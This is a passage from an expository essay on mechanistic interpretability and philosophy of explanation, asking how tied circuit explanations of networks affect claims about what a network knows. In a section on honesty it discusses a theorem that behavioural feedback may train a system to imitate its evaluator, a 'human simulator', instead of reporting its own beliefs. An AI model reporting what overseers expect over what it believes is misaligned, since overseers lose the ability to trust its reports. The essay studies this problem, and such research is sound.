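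Chughtai, Chan and Nanda argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the networks do this by multiplying matrices. A *representation* ρ assigns each permutation a matrix so that ρ(*a*)ρ(*b*) = ρ(*ab*). On their account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each possible answer *c* by the trace of ρ(*abc*⁻¹), the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. The trace is largest when this matrix is the identity, which happens when *c* = *ab*, so the right answer gets the highest score.

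They had substantial evidence for their account. Traces from only two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variance in one network's output scores. Replacing the real scores with this approximation reduced the network's test loss by 70%. Removing the parts that the account treats as essential destroyed the network's performance, while removing the rest did no harm.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) used the same set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that most neurons respond to sets of permutations known as cosets, such as all the permutations that send object 1 to position 5. Such a neuron adds a number for *a* to a number for *b*, and the two cancel exactly when *ab* belongs to the set. Twenty-five of these sets, one for each pairing of an object with a position, are enough to identify any permutation.

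Stander and colleagues found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the simplest representation, where each matrix is 1 or −1. They also showed that the earlier evidence had looked convincing because the number of these sets that contain both *ab* and *c* correlates with the trace. In one experiment, they replaced the network's activation function, which turns negative numbers into zero, with one that takes absolute values. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell. This result makes sense if, as they proposed, the network depends on whether a sum is zero, but the matrix account does not predict it.

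In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then found structure that both teams had missed. The matrices of a representation can shuffle the vectors in a finite set, as rotating a tetrahedron swaps its corners. They call such a set a ρ-set, and found that the networks' weights are built from these vectors. This structure also explains how the neurons work together, which neither earlier account fully explained.

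To test the accounts, the researchers trained 100 networks and turned explanations of the networks into compact proofs of their accuracy. Their own proof builds an idealised network that follows the ρ-set account exactly. Because this network is symmetric, running it once is enough to check its accuracy on every input. The proof then puts an upper limit on how much the real network can differ from the idealised one.

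| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not given |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |

The ρ-set proof guaranteed nearly 100% accuracy for about half of the networks and nothing for the other half, so the average is not typical of either group. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks in the second group did not match their account, for example because they lacked some of the required pairs of vectors. They could not obtain a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation.

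This stricter score broke the apparent tie, but neither original account was the best. Each correctly described a property of individual neurons, and Wu and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have the ρ-set form exactly when they have both properties. As in ARC's example circuit, the two explanations seemed tied for best only until somebody found a better one.

The zero for the coset account is weaker evidence than it looks, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and Wu and colleagues may have made some assumptions more pessimistic than necessary. Passing interventions is not decisive either. When they repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit, the results pointed in the same direction as before. A tight proof is strong evidence for an explanation, but no one had such a proof for about half of these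 tiny networks.

Later work extends parts of both original accounts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) generalises cosets to approximate cosets and argues that networks use them for both modular addition and permutations. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) proves that, in an idealised form of training, each neuron almost surely settles on a single irreducible representation, one that cannot be split into smaller ones. This result gives a theoretical reason for the pattern that Chughtai and colleagues observed, which cosets alone do not fully explain, but it does not show which complete algorithm a given network uses.

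### Circuits in language models

Nobody can list all the explanations of a language model, but several teams in 2026 looked for more than one. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* restricts the search to groups of 12 neurons, each of which has only 4,096 subsets. The test questions require two steps. For example, the model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar" to a question about *The Lion King*. Copying activations from a question about the film's main character into 12 selected neurons changes the answer to "Simba". Doing the same to 12 random neurons never changed an answer.

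| Model | Questions tested | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Also changed by separate subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 |

The last column counts questions where two non-overlapping subsets of neurons could each change the answer alone. This was much more common when the model was less confident. It happened for 13 of the 15 questions where the right answer had a small lead, and for 4 of the 13 where the lead was larger. The analysis was exploratory, with a cut-off chosen after seeing some of the results.

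Two such subsets may do the same job as parts of one mechanism. The neurons' effects roughly add up, so when the right answer scores only slightly higher than the alternative, half of the group may be enough to change the model's answer. Still, the result rules out the claim that the model needs this particular group of 12 neurons.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether circuits that look different do different things. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a token (a word or piece of a word) from earlier in a sequence, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The circuits' connections differed when the researchers varied how common the tokens were. Yet connections found only with rare tokens also helped the models copy common ones, and vice versa. In every model but the smallest, a core shared by most of the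 circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance.

Repeating the extraction with equally common tokens also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, depending on small differences in the data. Their tests can detect circuits that differ in function as well as in structure, and did so in small transformers that the researchers had trained to follow two separate rules. But the researchers did not look for differences inside components or between positions in the text.

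*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found the opposite for its own circuits, which were not functionally interchangeable. Low overlap between two circuits' connections is therefore not enough to tell whether they work differently, so each pair has to be tested.

Whether explanations agree also depends on their level of detail. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The component circuits were similar across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks. The neuron circuits were specific to a task but varied from one example to the next. Coarse explanations can therefore agree just because they leave out what distinguishes one task from another.

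Makou and colleagues found a related problem in how researchers evaluate circuits. A common test keeps every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the circuit leaves out. This raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A tie on this test may therefore be between two circuits larger than the ones proposed.

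### From tiny networks to large ones

The tiny networks show that an explanation can pass the usual tests without being unique, but the numbers of explanations found for them do not carry over to large networks. An XOR network has only four noise-free inputs, so an explanation has few chances to fail, and many of the 45,543 interpretations differ only in where they divide the same activations. A language model's behaviour is far more varied, which should rule out many explanations that would pass on four inputs.

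Large networks have far more possible explanations. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, larger networks had more explanations, but networks trained on more tasks had fewer. A language model is both larger and trained on many more tasks, and the experiments cannot determine which effect would be stronger. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies language models that grade text, gives some reason to expect more ties, because the larger models in its sample spread their processing over many equivalent paths, while smaller ones used fewer.

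Other instability comes from the method. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples that define a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. Sparse autoencoders break activations down into features, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among their weaknesses that these features change with the random seed. When two runs give different answers, we can't tell whether the answers tie until we score both on the same data.

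For a large network, researchers can show that a tie exists by finding a second explanation that scores as well as the first, but a failed search does not show that there is no tie. Repeating the search with different seeds, equivalent examples and more than one search method gives a lower bound on the number of tied explanations. Makou and colleagues suggest keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This is a practical way to find a stable core, but it can discard a rare explanation that scores as well as the common ones.

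## Checking whether tied explanations disagree about what the network knows

A tie affects what a network counts as knowing only if the tied explanations disagree about the fact in question. Often they don't. Two explanations may describe one computation in different words, or one may describe single neurons while the other describes what large groups of neurons do together. Someone judging an attribution can check for disagreement in four steps:

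1. State the attribution exactly, including the inputs it covers. "The network knows about diamonds" is too vague. "On tonight's input, the network computes whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and its prediction depends on this" is precise enough to check.
2. List the internal variables in each explanation and write down what their values stand for, using the same terms for every explanation.
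3. In each explanation, look for a variable that carries the fact and for a path from that variable to the output. Mark the explanation as supporting the attribution if it has both, denying it if it rules out either one, and silent otherwise.
4. Compare the results across the tied explanations.

The second step removes disagreements that are only about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* discusses an example from Hilary Putnam, in which Ernie finds three coins in his bag and counts three objects. Maxi counts seven, because she also counts each of the three pairs and all three coins together. The simplest diagnosis is that they mean different things by "object". Similarly, if one explanation finds three features in a layer and another finds seven, they may mean different things by "feature".

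However, giving two variables the same label does not show that they play the same causal role. *SharedSAE* (2026) describes the activations of four language models with a single dictionary of features. One label fitted all four models for 88 of 90 features, and strengthening a feature pushed every model towards the same concept. These results do not establish that a shared feature has the same causal role in each model, because the models may still use it differently when they make predictions. The same is true of variables that share a label in two explanations of one network. Attributing knowledge of a fact to a network requires that the network use the fact, so the list of variables also has to record what each variable affects.

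### Marking the two-route network

In the network that compares two cameras by two routes, either route alone explains the output, and the two tie if we count only two-input gates. Suppose each explanation includes the claim that its own route produces the output and the other contributes nothing. The third step then gives these results:

| The network computes and uses whether ... | Route A alone | Route B alone |
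|---|---|---|
| the cameras disagree | supports | supports |
| only the first camera shows the diamond | supports | denies |
| only the second camera shows the diamond | supports | denies |
| both cameras show the diamond | denies | supports |
| at least one camera shows the diamond | denies | supports |

The tie affects the other attributions but not the first, because each route ends in a value that is 1 exactly when the cameras disagree. Suppose the owner wants to know whether the network distinguishes a diamond on both cameras from a diamond on neither. In Route A, every gate outputs 0 in both situations, so the computation doesn't distinguish them. In Route B, two gates change from 0 to 1.

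The denials depend on the claim that the other route contributes nothing. Route B's gates are in the network whichever explanation we prefer, so according to the explanation that uses only Route A, the network still computes whether both cameras show the diamond but does not use the result. Without the claim that the other route contributes nothing, each explanation would describe only part of the network, and both could be true. If the explanation must also cover interventions, only the one with both routes remains, and it supports all five attributions.

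Even then, the verdict depends on what counts as using a fact. When only the first camera shows the diamond, the Route A gate that detects this is on, but forcing it off doesn't change the output because Route B still works. Forcing the same gate on when both cameras show the diamond makes the output wrong. So the gate can affect the output, but the network doesn't need it in the situation it detects. Under a strict reading of "uses", the explanation would imply that the network doesn't know the fact, instead of supporting the claim that it does. The first step should therefore specify which reading applies.

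### The same explanation in different words

Philosophers have a well-known comparison for harmless ties, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* introduces through W. V. O. Quine's story of a linguist studying an unknown language. A rabbit runs past, a speaker shouts "Gavagai!", and the linguist tentatively translates this as "Lo, a rabbit!" She must then guess how the sentence divides into words and what each word contributes. Different sets of guesses can fit everything the speakers do, because she can offset a change in one translation by changing others.

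Quine concluded that there is no fact of the matter about what the speakers mean. Davidson agreed that several interpretations fit equally well, but thought that choosing between them was like choosing between Fahrenheit and Celsius. For him, meaning is the structure these interpretations share. According to *Measuring the Mental*, an article on this analogy, Davidson used the analogy to extend Quine's thesis from language to all mental states.

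An attribution of knowledge should survive translation between explanations that differ only in notation, just as some comparisons of temperature survive conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. If a kitchen is at 20°C and a cellar is at 10°C, the kitchen is warmer on both scales, but it has twice as many degrees only in Celsius, because the Fahrenheit readings are 68 and 50. Similarly, a gate in Route B might mean "both cameras show the diamond" in one explanation and "at least one camera does not show it" in another that swaps the meanings of 0 and 1. Under both explanations, the network computes whether both cameras show the diamond.

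Davidson's comparison assumes that the competing interpretations describe the same structure. The conversion formula proves this for temperature, but someone has to supply the translation between explanations of a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from geometry. One theory treats points as basic and defines regions as sets of points, while another treats regions as basic and defines points as converging sets of regions. Putnam thought the two were equivalent as descriptions but contradicted each other. Barrett and Halvorson replied that they are in essence the same theory, because each contains the other's objects and only the starting vocabulary differs.

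Two explanations restate each other if the internal variables of each can be defined from those of the other, and corresponding variables have the same effects. The camera routes fail this test in both directions. Swapping the two cameras leaves both of Route B's intermediate values unchanged, so those values cannot determine which camera shows the diamond and cannot define Route A's. Route A's intermediate values are 0 both when the two cameras show the diamond and when neither does, so they cannot define Route B's. The routes are therefore rival explanations, and the disagreements in the table are real.

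The definitions must not use the network's raw inputs. If they could use the inputs *a* and *b*, anyone could define "*a* and *b*", and every explanation of the network would be a restatement of every other.

### Explanations at different levels

Suppose the vault's predictor simulates the room atom by atom. One explanation describes how the network updates each atom's position and calculates which light reaches the camera, without mentioning a diamond. Another describes the network as tracking a diamond. The two need not conflict, because the diamond is a particular arrangement of carbon atoms.

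The first explanation leaves out the diamond, but that should not count as evidence that the network doesn't track it. The explanation also leaves out doors, thieves and temperature, so the same reasoning would imply that the network tracks none of those either. Every network can also be described as arithmetic on its weights, which fits perfectly and mentions nothing in the outside world. Suppose this description tied for best, and we took whatever it left out as something the network doesn't track. A rule requiring every tied explanation to agree would then leave the network with no knowledge of the world. A score that penalises length will often keep the full arithmetic out of the tie, but shorter low-level explanations cause the same problem.

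An explanation can leave out a piece of knowledge without ruling out that the network has it. We can test this by adding the claim that the network has that knowledge to the explanation and checking whether the two conflict. For example, an explanation in terms of atoms is consistent with the claim that the atoms form a diamond and that the predicted image depends on their arrangement. But an explanation on which stored associations between actions and pixels produce the whole image conflicts with the claim that the network tracks a diamond, because it leaves no role for a diamond.

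An explanation that lacks a term used in a claim can sometimes still support the claim, if the term can be defined using what the explanation does contain. For example, a diamond is a large enough lattice of carbon atoms, so a short program could search the simulated positions for one. The ELK report's direct translator does much the same when it searches a predictor's map of the room. But the definition must not add too much computation of its own. The positions of all the atoms might also determine whether the police will catch the thief next year, but working this out could take far more computation than the network performs. There is no obvious point between these cases at which a definition becomes too complicated, so it will sometimes be debatable whether an explanation supports a claim.

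### Scrambled interpretations

All of these checks assume that we can tell a reasonable translation from an absurd one. Putnam's argument about reference challenges that assumption. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* explains that the simplest version of the argument only rearranges the objects in the world. If we place a list of everything that exists beside a shuffled copy, we can reinterpret each word to apply to the shuffled counterparts of the things it used to apply to. "Cat" may now apply to cherries. If every word changes in this coordinated way, every sentence keeps its truth value, so the truth of our sentences cannot determine which interpretation is right.

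Putnam also gave a version in which most words keep their usual meaning. He defined "cat\*" and "mat\*" so that in the actual world cherries are cats\* and trees are mats\*, but "A cat is on a mat" and "A cat\* is on a mat\*" have the same truth value in every possible world. Another version uses Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any consistent set of sentences in standard logic is true under some interpretation. If the world contains enough things, we can map the words of an ideal theory onto them so that the whole theory is true.

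The argument carries over to eliciting latent knowledge. People's answers about the vault are the sentences, the predictor's activations are the objects, and a reporter that translates between them supplies the interpretation. Training rewards any interpretation that makes the answers true. Such an interpretation might match the word "diamond" to the network's representation of an egg, if the other words change to compensate. Where the camera fooled the people who wrote the answers, a scrambled interpretation could even fit better than the correct one, because the correct one makes their mistaken answers false. So even a reporter guaranteed to only translate, and never make anything up, could translate wrongly. Sutter and colleagues state the same problem precisely in their theorem that an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm to any network that solves the task.

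If scrambled explanations tie with sensible ones, almost every claim about what the network knows will follow from one explanation and conflict with another. We would then learn nothing about the network from the comparison in the fourth step.

Philosophers' standard reply to Putnam is that making a sentence true is different from meeting the requirement it describes. Suppose we add the rule that "diamond" must refer to the things that cause people to use the word. Putnam would answer that this rule is just more theory, and that we can reinterpret "cause" so that the rule comes out true under a scrambled interpretation. Michael Devitt and David Lewis objected that the rule requires an actual causal link, and reinterpreting a sentence doesn't create one. Michael Resnick added that a theory may be unable to express some of the conditions we place on its interpretation, so making all its sentences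 true cannot guarantee that those conditions hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an apparent consensus that Lewis and Resnick are right, but leaves open whether newer versions of Putnam's argument by Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button escape the objection. Putnam eventually rejected the argument, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Challenges to Metaphysical Realism*.

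The same idea suggests several practical limits on how to interpret a neural network, one of which is to penalize complex explanations. Specifying an arbitrary shuffle of 100 objects takes log₂(100!), about 525 bits, so a scrambled explanation would score far worse than an otherwise equal one. But a systematic shuffle, such as replacing every object with the next one on the list, takes only a few bits to specify. Complexity also depends on the language of description. If a language had a basic word for cats\*, the ordinary concept of a cat would need the long definition.

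Lewis responded to this dependence by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, and that when a word's use fits several properties, the word refers to the most natural one. For example, being a diamond is more natural than being a diamond before midnight and an egg afterwards. Short descriptions are a better guide if the basic terms of the language stand for natural properties. It is less clear how to apply this inside a network, where the variables that make prediction easiest may not match any property people find natural.

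Researchers can also test how the network uses a variable. If an interpretation matches "diamond" to the representation of an egg, changing that representation should change the diamond in the predicted video. If the egg changes instead, the interpretation is wrong. Reinterpreting the result cannot rescue the scrambled interpretation, because the pixels are fixed in advance. *Putnam's Paradox* makes the same point about the word "water". If the world contains only finitely many water molecules, a theory that needs infinitely many samples of water is false on any interpretation under which "water" means water. Putnam's argument holds against such examples only if nothing we have accepted fixes what the word refers to. A network's inputs and outputs fix much of what the terms in an interpretation refer to. But unrestricted maps like those of Sutter and colleagues can pass causal tests, so these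 tests also need a limit on complexity.

A variable's history can help show what it represents when its present role leaves that unclear. The name "Neptune" refers to a planet partly because astronomers gave it that name and later speakers passed it on. Researchers could similarly save copies of a network during training and check which variable appears when the training data first includes diamonds. This would be evidence for how to label the variable, though its role may change later.

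### When agreement is guaranteed

Under some conditions, theorems guarantee that different models or explanations have something in common. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains them with hidden variables, or latents, which may be quite different. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. She gets one exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

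- **Mediation.** Once Λ is known, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything that connects them.
- **Redundancy.** Each observation alone determines Λ, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

Bob's latent must also satisfy mediation, so all the information that the two observations share passes through it. Λ is part of that shared information because Alice could read it from either observation, so Bob's latent determines Λ. Conversely, suppose Λ is a function of every latent Bob could use. He could use *X*₁ or *X*₂, since each trivially satisfies mediation, so each observation must determine Λ, which is the redundancy condition.

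A latent that satisfies both conditions is called natural. The temperature of a gas in a closed container is an example. Any sizeable part of the gas is enough to determine the temperature, and given the temperature, the detailed states of distant parts are approximately independent. An explanation in terms of molecules need not mention temperature, but if it accounts for all the dependence between the parts, it contains enough information to determine the temperature.

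The theorem allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times, and finds the median of each batch, which is in effect whether heads or tails came up more often. Knowing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median, so the theorem guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

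For the vault, let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the pictures from the two cameras. If both cameras are reliable, and the diamond's presence is the only thing connecting their pictures, then its presence is a natural latent. Two tied explanations that each fully account for the connection must both contain that information. But if a thief alters one camera, the owner can no longer tell from its picture whether the diamond is there, and redundancy fails. If the thief alters both to show the same fake, the pictures share the appearance of a diamond instead of its presence. The guarantee therefore fails when the cameras have been tampered with, which is what worries the owner most. Many pairs of observations have no natural latent, even approximately. And since Bob's latent may be a raw observation, the theorem shows only that the information is present, not that the network extracts and uses it.

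A theorem in *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) deals more directly with the variables inside a network. It covers language models that turn a text *x* into a vector **f**(*x*), called its embedding, and each possible next token *y* into a vector **g**(*y*). The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(**f**(*x*) · **g**(*y*)). Two models can have different vectors but identical probabilities. For example, multiplying every **f** by an invertible matrix **M** and every **g** by the inverse transpose of **M** leaves all the dot products unchanged. This is a change of coordinates, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

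Marconato and colleagues proved that two such models can differ only by this kind of linear change, once we remove the components that don't affect the probabilities. Some linear properties therefore hold in every model with the same probabilities or in none of them. For example, suppose adding the question "Is the text written in English?" changes a text's embedding by a linear map plus a constant shift. Researchers can then use a linear formula to predict the model's answer from the embedding of the text alone. If this works in one model, it works in every model with the same probabilities, provided the relevant directions lie in the part of the vector space that affects those probabilities.

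Other properties carry over less well. The difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" may be parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest" in one model but not in an equivalent one, because components that don't affect the output can vary freely. The theorem also requires the two models to share a vocabulary and give exactly the same probabilities for every text, which separately trained models are unlikely to do. It also doesn't cover how **f** is computed. In the camera network, the corresponding agreement would cover the final value, which both routes share, but would not settle the dispute about the intermediate gates.

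Richens and Everitt proved a third result, which Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) restate in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. As an agent gets closer to choosing the best available action under every change in how its environment behaves, its internal representation comes arbitrarily close to the environment's true causal model. If a predictor were this capable, correct explanations of it would have to attribute nearly the same causal model to it. That model would represent the diamond and its image on camera separately, at least if both are variables in the environment.

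The result holds for almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best action must depend on how the environment behaves, and the action must not affect the outcome by changing the environment. The first condition is mild, but the second could fail once the vault selects plans based on how good their predicted videos look, because the predictions then influence what happens in the room. Ceriscioli and Mohan have partly extended the theorem to such cases. A bigger obstacle is that the theorem requires acting optimally under every possible change, which is much more demanding than doing well on the training data. Explanations that agree about the causal model can also still disagree about which internal variable represents the diamond, or whether a particular prediction used it.

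### Honesty according to a single model

Friedl and colleagues use causal models of this kind to define honesty. They represent an agent's beliefs as one subjective causal model. An answer to a question about a variable is honest if it gives the value that is most probable under this model, given what the agent observes. An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats their mistaken report that a player is offside.

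The definition of honesty assumes that we know which subjective model the agent has. It also assumes that this model contains the same variables as the true model of the environment, which ignores differences in level and vocabulary. If two tied explanations attribute different subjective models to a predictor, they may also imply different honest answers. The most probable answer might be "the diamond is gone" under one model and "the diamond is there" under the other. The definition then needs a rule for ties, as the definition of knowledge does.

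Within this framework, Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty. Suppose an engineer trains a system to judge whether code is correct, and every label in the training data is right. The system may learn to report what it believes, like the direct translator, or to predict what the engineer would conclude, like the human simulator. The two differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. If training does not favour one agent over another when both perform optimally on the training data, it may produce either. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, then under the same conditions as Richens and Everitt's theorem, every agent that is fully capable by the standard of that feedback learns to imitate the evaluator.

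This does not show that training always produces a dishonest agent, and the theorem does not cover a process that favours honest agents for some other reason. The result also does not rule out methods that inspect the network's internal computation. But those methods rely on explanations of the network, so they have to deal with tied explanations. They also have to deal with explanations that lack the variable a question is about, since the shared-variable assumption may fail for advanced systems. Friedl and colleagues ask what an honest answer would be if the question concerns a variable that corresponds to nothing in the agent's model of the world.

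## Requiring every tied explanation to support the attribution

When tied explanations disagree, the most cautious response is to credit the network only with what they all support. Let *T* be the set of tied explanations of a network *M*. The *every rule* attributes knowledge of *P* to *M* only if *T* is nonempty and every explanation in *T* supports *P*.

*T* must not be empty, because a claim about every member of an empty set is trivially true. In some of Méloux and colleagues' networks, no explanation passed the tests. If *T* could be empty, the rule would imply that those networks know everything.

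The every rule is less strict than requiring uniqueness, which attributes knowledge of *P* only if *T* has exactly one member and that member supports *P*. The two rules agree when there is no tie. In the two-camera network, Route A and Route B both support the claim that the network computes whether the cameras disagree, so the every rule allows this attribution but not the other four in the table. Requiring uniqueness rules out all five, including the one nobody disputes.

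Saying that the network doesn't know *P* should likewise require every tied explanation to deny *P*. Unless the tied explanations all support *P* or all deny it, we can't say either that the network knows *P* or that it doesn't.

### Truth under every interpretation

Requiring every tied explanation to support the attribution follows the logic of supervaluationism, a method for reasoning about statements that may have no definite truth value. Bas van Fraassen introduced it in the 1960s for sentences with names that refer to nothing, and Kit Fine applied it to vague words in 1975. The word "tall" has no exact boundary, but there are many acceptable places to draw one, such as 180 cm or 182 cm. A statement is true if it is true for every acceptable boundary, false if it is false for every acceptable boundary, and otherwise neither. So it is neither true nor false that a man of 181 cm is tall.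 But it is true that he is either tall or not tall, and that if he is tall, so is his taller brother.

If an attribution counts only when every explanation in the tied set *T* supports it, then the attributions that count are consistent with each other as long as each explanation is consistent. Any single explanation in *T* supports all of them, so they could contradict each other only if that explanation contradicted itself. And if every explanation supports *P* and every explanation supports *Q*, then every explanation supports *P* and *Q* together.

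This rule can allow us to attribute a disjunction to the network without attributing either of its parts. On Route A, the network uses whether only the first camera shows the diamond, and on Route B, it uses whether both cameras do. Both explanations therefore support the claim that it uses one of these facts or the other. This is a disjunction of two claims about the network, not a claim that the network computes whether "both cameras or only the first" show the diamond, which is just the value of the input *a*. A researcher can use the disjunction to decide which gates to test next, but it is little help to an owner who needs to know about one fact in particular.

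Theories of counterfactuals face the same choice between "false" and "no verdict". "If someone had tossed this coin, it would have landed heads" is about the situations most like the actual one in which someone tosses it, and situations where it lands heads and where it lands tails may be equally close. As *Ordering Semantics* explains, David Lewis permits such ties and Robert Stalnaker prohibits them. For Lewis, the statement is true only if the coin lands heads in all the closest situations, so a tie makes both it and the matching statement about tails false. Stalnaker's theory always selects a single situation, but where nothing determines which one, he used supervaluations, so that neither statement is true or false. Stalnaker's answer suits the vault better, because telling the owner it is false that the predictor knows about the theft would suggest evidence of ignorance, when researchers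 have only found that the tied explanations disagree.

Ordinary speech is less strict than this requirement. Lewis (1979) considers what Caesar would have done if he had been in command in Korea. It may be right to say in one conversation that he would have used the atom bomb, and in another that he would have used catapults, but not to say both together. A researcher could likewise describe the camera network by Route A on one occasion and Route B on another, but what the vault's owner should believe about the predictor can't change with the conversation.

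### Lewis on tied systems of laws

The closest precedent for the every rule is Lewis's account of laws of nature. Lewis wanted to separate laws from accidents without assuming that the world contains anything beyond what happens in it. For example, a mile-wide sphere of uranium-235 can't exist because it would explode, whereas it is only an accident that no sphere of gold is that wide. Lewis compares all the true deductive systems that describe the world. A system that lists every fact is strong but not simple, and a system whose only axiom is that 2 + 2 = 4 is simple but weak. The best system is the one that best balances strength and simplicity, and the laws are the regularities it contains. Like the definition of knowledge by the best explanation, this account ranks candidates by a score and takes its answer from the best one.

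In 1973, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature*, Lewis held that laws belong to all the true systems with a best combination of simplicity and strength, so a law had to appear in every system tied for best. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, repeated this rule: "Or, in case of ties, in every ideal system." Loew and Jaag, in *What Humeans should say about tied best systems*, report that by 1994 he required a single best system and concluded that a tie leaves a world with no laws. He objected that the earlier rule "could leave us with next to no laws".

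It is odd to answer that objection by going from next to no laws to none at all, unless the few regularities that the tied systems share don't deserve to be called laws. Lewis also hoped that the problem would not arise. He wrote that if nature is kind, one system will come first under any standards of simplicity, strength and balance (quoted in Meyer 2025, *Best Systems in Lawless Worlds*). PhilPapers' *Best-Systems Analyses* states an even stronger requirement, that the laws come from the one system that does far better than any competitor. In terms of scores, that is uniqueness with a wide tolerance. ARC's example circuit meets Lewis's condition, since its 23-bit explanation comes first under any reasonable encoding, but the camera network does not.

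An example from Michael Tooley shows how much the two rules can differ. A world has ten types of particle, which can interact in 55 ways, counting interactions between particles of the same type. Physicists have found laws for 54 of these interactions, but by chance X-particles never meet Y-particles. Loew and Jaag treat this as a possible tie between systems with different laws for the missing case. If the systems agree about everything else, Lewis's earlier rule keeps 54 laws and his later rule keeps none. A dataset can have a similar gap, for example if the diamond never appears on both cameras. It would be extreme to withdraw every claim about a network because its explanations differ on one untested combination.

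But the part that tied systems share may lack the virtues that made each of them best. Van Fraassen, in *Laws and Symmetry*, compares this to wealth. One rich man has a great deal of land but little money, and another has many houses but little land, so a person who has only as much of each as every rich man has may not be rich. Similarly, what the tied explanations share may explain very little. In the camera network, the attribution they all support restates the output. Explanations of the same predictions always agree on those predictions, so an attribution they all support is informative only if it goes beyond them.

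Ned Hall proposed a third response to ties, which is that it is indeterminate what the laws are. He illustrates it with two theories, Safe and Sorry, that are equally simple and agree about everything that ever happens. They differ about a particle collider experiment, which nobody performs because it would cause a second Big Bang if Sorry is true. The laws the theories share don't determine what the experiment would do. Physicists would still assume that one theory is right, and Loew and Jaag concede that none of the three responses can account for this assumption.

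Hall then changes the story so that the experiment is harmless but expensive. He argues that if the best systems make the laws what they are, physicists who know that two systems tie already know everything about the laws, so they would have no reason to pay for the experiment. Loew and Jaag reply that the physicists would gain more useful laws, because breaking the tie would settle what would have happened in cases that never occur and would leave one theory to work with instead of two. They admit that the physicists would think they were finding out which theory is true, not making one true.

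The same challenge applies to defining knowledge by explanation. If the definition is final, a researcher who has proved that two explanations tie has nothing more to learn about what the network knows. Yet the researcher can still change the value of a gate and watch the output, and the result doesn't depend on how anyone scored the explanations. This is a reason to treat the requirement that every tied explanation support an attribution as a policy for handling evidence, not as part of the definition. If the correct explanation is among those tied, the policy guarantees that every attribution it allows is correct. That guarantee is lost if the correct explanation is missing, as it was when researchers had only the first two accounts of group multiplication.

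### Finding what all the explanations share

Programs that reason with rules of thumb can also reach rival sets of conclusions. Suppose that Quakers are usually pacifists, that Republicans usually are not, and that Nixon was both. Applying either rule blocks the other, so there are two complete sets of conclusions, which logicians call extensions. *Sceptical inference* accepts a conclusion only if it holds in every extension, while *credulous inference* accepts it if it holds in at least one.

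Sceptical inference is hard to compute. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that, for a standard logic of this kind, it is complete for the complexity class Π₂ᵖ, which most researchers believe is harder than NP. Even checking one proposed extension requires solving hard logical problems, and the number of extensions can grow exponentially with the number of rules.

The every rule can also accept a conclusion for conflicting reasons. If pacifists and their opponents both tend to be politically active, both extensions imply that Nixon was politically active. John Horty has argued that reasoners should not always accept such conclusions, since each argument undermines the other. Similarly, both routes in the camera example support the claim that the network computes whether the cameras disagree, but they locate the result in different gates. The rule therefore attributes the knowledge without identifying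 a variable that someone could monitor.

For abductive explanations, there is a quick way to find what all the candidates share. An *abductive explanation* of a classifier's decision is a set of input features whose values guarantee that decision. In the formal definition from *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a set of features *X* is sufficient for a classifier κ and an input **v** if every input **x** that matches **v** on *X* also has κ(**x**) = κ(**v**). In one of the paper's examples, the input has four features. Fixing the first and fourth leaves four possible inputs, all in the same class, so those two features are sufficient. An explanation is minimal if none of its features can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

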